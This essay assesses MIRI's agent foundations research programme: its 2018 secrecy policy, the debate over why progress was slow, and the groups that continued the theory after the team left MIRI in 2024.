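In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares argued that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and did the outsiders little good. He compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could safely leave unread until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

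He also worried that a good theory of alignment might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Some mathematical ideas, such as interval arithmetic, carry no such risk. It tracks how large the rounding error in a calculation could be, which makes the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and Soares thought it was very difficult to predict which of the two an insight about alignment would resemble. Some researchers had begun to hold back from ideas they hadn't checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private.

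Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Outsiders would give less useful feedback, MIRI would have more trouble recruiting, and donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. He still predicted that the policy would speed up the research significantly.

Abram Demski, who worked on the Agent Foundations team, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that this seemed to slow it down significantly. He also found it hard to see how secret work would do any good. The idea at MIRI was always that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. Two outsiders found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof about natural latents only because the proof was public, which is an example of the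 kind of feedback he had in mind.

Secrecy also makes a short list of publications much weaker evidence of failure. Imagine that a productive group averages eight notable results over some period, and an unproductive group averages two. A donor thinks MIRI is equally likely to be either, then sees it publish one result. If it publishes everything, the chance that it is the productive kind falls to about 1%. If it publishes a random quarter of its results, the averages for published results are 2 and 0.5, and the chance is

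$$\frac{2e^{-2}}{2e^{-2}+0.5e^{-0.5}}\approx 47\%$$

The calculation assumes that results arrive independently and at a steady rate. The donor has learned almost nothing, so a thin public record from a secretive group does not show that the group failed or that it had hidden success.

Donors were in this position in 2018, when Soares reported that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns trust in successors. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". In its fundraiser that year, MIRI described its recent public results in agent foundations as relatively small compared with this paper and another on inner alignment, but donors could not check the solution. Six years later Demski still considered tiling his main research programme, so whatever Soares had found did not finish the subject.

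Secrecy is a weak defense of the research directions MIRI began in 2017, though. Soares and Yudkowsky knew what the private work contained and had strong reasons to look for successes in it. If they found too little to justify continuing, the work probably didn't contain a great result.

### Does MIRI's slow progress count against similar work?

In 2021 John Wentworth published *The Plan*, in which he proposed to develop a general theory of agents and gave himself about a 50% chance of success. Garrabrant argued in the comments that Wentworth should be less optimistic, because MIRI had been trying much the same thing.

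Garrabrant divided MIRI's work into three eras, named after their leading researchers: Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and himself (from 2017). Almost all the people changed between eras, but he thought all three groups had been trying to understand agents in general. If MIRI had cared only about one kind of AI, he argued, it would have rejected its proof-searching agents as too unrealistic. The three groups had therefore arrived at the same subject more or less separately, and so had Wentworth.

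He suggested, as a rule of thumb, that Wentworth should count MIRI's lack of progress against his own plan at least as much as if MIRI had worked on that exact plan for half as long.

Wentworth replied that MIRI had seldom aimed directly at a general theory. He went through its results and asked whether each would apply to a bacterium such as *E. coli*, which can be thought of as a very simple agent. He doubted that the work on proof-searching agents would. He thought logical induction probably would, but that it would add little to what we can learn about the bacterium from older theorems. *Embedded Agency* came closest, but Garrabrant had started it from the problems MIRI already had rather than from all the agents he could think of. Wentworth did not think that slow progress towards other goals showed that his goal was difficult. He had found the subject quite tractable when he approached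 it directly, and expected fairly fast progress.

Garrabrant and Wentworth endorsed each other's research, and their disagreement narrowed to the importance of reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself. Garrabrant thought reflection might be central. Wentworth expected it to become much easier once somebody had worked out the simpler parts of the theory, but he admitted that if he had thought it was the main obstacle, he would have followed a path much like MIRI's. He also agreed that a real solution to the tiling problem would require progress on the general theory.

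Wentworth's reply is reasonable, but he predicted fast progress, and almost five years later nobody has published a general theory of agents that other researchers accept. His theorems with Lorell on natural latents are a start on one part of such a theory. So far, Garrabrant's caution has held up better than Wentworth's prediction.

Garrabrant did not think his argument was very strong, because so few people had done the work. He put the average at about four researchers over ten years, which comes to 40 person-years. If the team stayed that size until it left MIRI in mid-2024, the total would be about 50. With an average of three researchers it would be about 38, and with six it would be 75. These figures assume everybody worked full time on the subject. They leave out researchers who published too little for outsiders to notice, and people elsewhere who worked on the same problems.

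Fifty person-years is roughly the time ten students spend on doctorates. By the shallow review's estimate, 500 or more people work on iterative alignment, and together they put in that much time about every five weeks.

We can use these numbers to check how much Wentworth ought to have changed his mind. Suppose he thought it equally likely that the theory would take an average of 40 or 400 person-years to find, with the same chance of success in every year of work. Under Garrabrant's rule, MIRI's 40 person-years count as 20 years of unsuccessful work. The probability that the theory is the easier kind then falls from 50% to

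$$\frac{e^{-20/40}}{e^{-20/40}+e^{-20/400}}\approx 39\%$$

If MIRI had been doing exactly the same work as Wentworth, all 40 years would count and the figure would be 29%. Either way, the evidence should make him less confident, but it is much too weak to show that the task is hopeless.

### Too hard, misguided, understaffed or too late?

If the problems were simply too hard, we would expect other capable people to get stuck on them too, and to some extent they have. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers outside MIRI have not agreed on a solution to the shutdown problem either. But MIRI's researchers had two clear successes in 2016, with logical induction and the grain of truth problem. So difficulty might explain why some of the problems remain open, but not every problem on the agenda was too hard.

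If MIRI's approach were mistaken, its theorems would instead stay unused while people using other methods made progress on related questions. The best evidence of this pattern is the work on belief states and world models, but those studies did not try to answer most of MIRI's questions. For example, a theory of the beliefs a language model represents about a hidden source does not explain how an agent could trust a smarter successor.

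The directions begun in 2017 also tested MIRI's approach. If its only mistake had been relying on pure mathematics, writing software should have helped. The work still failed, which suggests either that the confusions were hard to resolve by any method or that MIRI was trying to resolve the wrong ones. Soares could not tell which in 2020, and outsiders have less information than he did.

If a shortage of people held the research back, hiring more should have brought more results. MIRI expected this of the newer directions, since engineers could do much of the work, but it had trouble hiring. In 2017 it set a goal of adding ten research staff over the next two years, and by its 2018 fundraiser it had added two. At least in that first year, it never really tested whether more staff would help. A shortage of people is a more plausible explanation for agent foundations, because four people are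 very few for a subject with so many open problems. Money was not the constraint when the team left, since MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

The last explanation, that time ran short, fits MIRI's own statements best. As it would predict, MIRI stopped the research while still respecting it, its decisions followed changes in its forecasts about AI, and the researchers carried on when somebody else paid them. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI. Research that might take 30 years to produce results looks unpromising to somebody with that forecast.

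But a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. A reader of the 2024 announcement pointed out that MIRI was campaigning to halt AI development, and asked why it wouldn't fund research for people to use during the halt. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI still funded some other alignment research. So its leaders seem to have doubted both that there would be extra time and that agent foundations was the best use of it.

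Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to smarter people. This is close to saying the problem is too hard. When there is a deadline, this explanation is difficult to separate from the last one, because a problem that would take today's researchers 100 years is too hard for them and would also be solved too late.

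MIRI has not published a detailed postmortem of the agent foundations work, though another reader of the announcement wanted one and it would be useful here. Soares and Yudkowsky know the research well and had good reason to defend a team they had set up, so their loss of hope is evidence against the research. It would be stronger evidence if they had named the problems they expected to solve by 2024 and explained why they hadn't solved them.

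### The researchers after MIRI

By August 2024, Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision about the team's future, then on grant applications and looking for work. He set up a page where supporters could pay him monthly, and continued roughly as before on the advice of people inside and outside MIRI.

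Tiling remained his priority, but he planned to work more publicly and hold many of his research calls as open discussions. He and two colleagues published their theorems on self-trust the following year, so this line of work continued after the team left MIRI.

Some supporters thought the separation might even help. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research should be ready in case AI systems could soon help with it. After talking to the team, the supporter decided that its members would be better off outside an organisation that had lost hope in their work. At the time, the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda.

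No single organisation has replaced MIRI's team, but several groups now bring together people working on the theory. Iliad runs conferences on the mathematics of alignment and held its first conference two months after the team left. It announced Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy among the speakers and planned for more than 100 people. Iliad says the second conference was about the same size, and it expected 150 to 200 people at the third, in August 2026. The programme is much broader than MIRI's old agenda and includes debate and the theory of how neural networks learn. A narrower conference on agent foundations took place at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people, according to Iliad's *Announcing*.

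Dellago lists two other new groups, Principia and AIXI Labs. Principia studies how modern machine-learning systems learn and generalise. AIXI Labs wants to use Hutter's AIXI model to strengthen the case that superintelligent AI is dangerous, and to develop ways to make it safer. MIRI's researchers began by arguing that AIXI was the wrong ideal, so the renewed work on it shows that the field is still far from agreeing on a replacement.

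The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) tries to train new theorists. It offered 30 free places at a month-long seminar near Prague in spring 2026, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a $79,000 grant to AFFINE in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a private donor later paid for the seminar. In February 2026 the organisers were still looking for money for an 11-month follow-on fellowship, according to *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*. AFFINE hopes to eventually create and support several research organisations.

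The organisers deliberately did not judge participants by their output. They argue in *AFFINE A Retrospective* that most training programmes demand results within months, which pushes newcomers towards already-defined problems. Participants found it hard to believe that their output would not be judged, and kept trying to produce something. One recalled that the organisers stopped the event halfway through to tell everybody that they were focusing far too much on legible output.

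This is a sensible way to encourage slow thinking, but it gives a donor very little evidence to judge the seminar by. The organisers say that "the numbers don't matter", but they also report that participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. A month of persuasive lectures could have a large effect on people's understanding whether or not the lectures were right. A more informative measure would be whether, in a few years, the participants had solved or usefully restated any problem that people outside the network cared about.

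AI may also change how much a small group can do. Demski reported in 2026 that with Anthropic's Claude 4.8, he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". AFFINE's organisers expect AI to be much better at solving well-defined problems than at deciding which problems to define, so they think human theorists will matter more as the technical work gets easier.

These groups' work is a better test of the competing explanations than MIRI's withdrawal was. They work more openly than MIRI did, involve more people and have AI to help with the mathematics. If theorems about trust in successors still need the same very strong assumptions several years from now, it will be harder to blame secrecy or a lack of staff.
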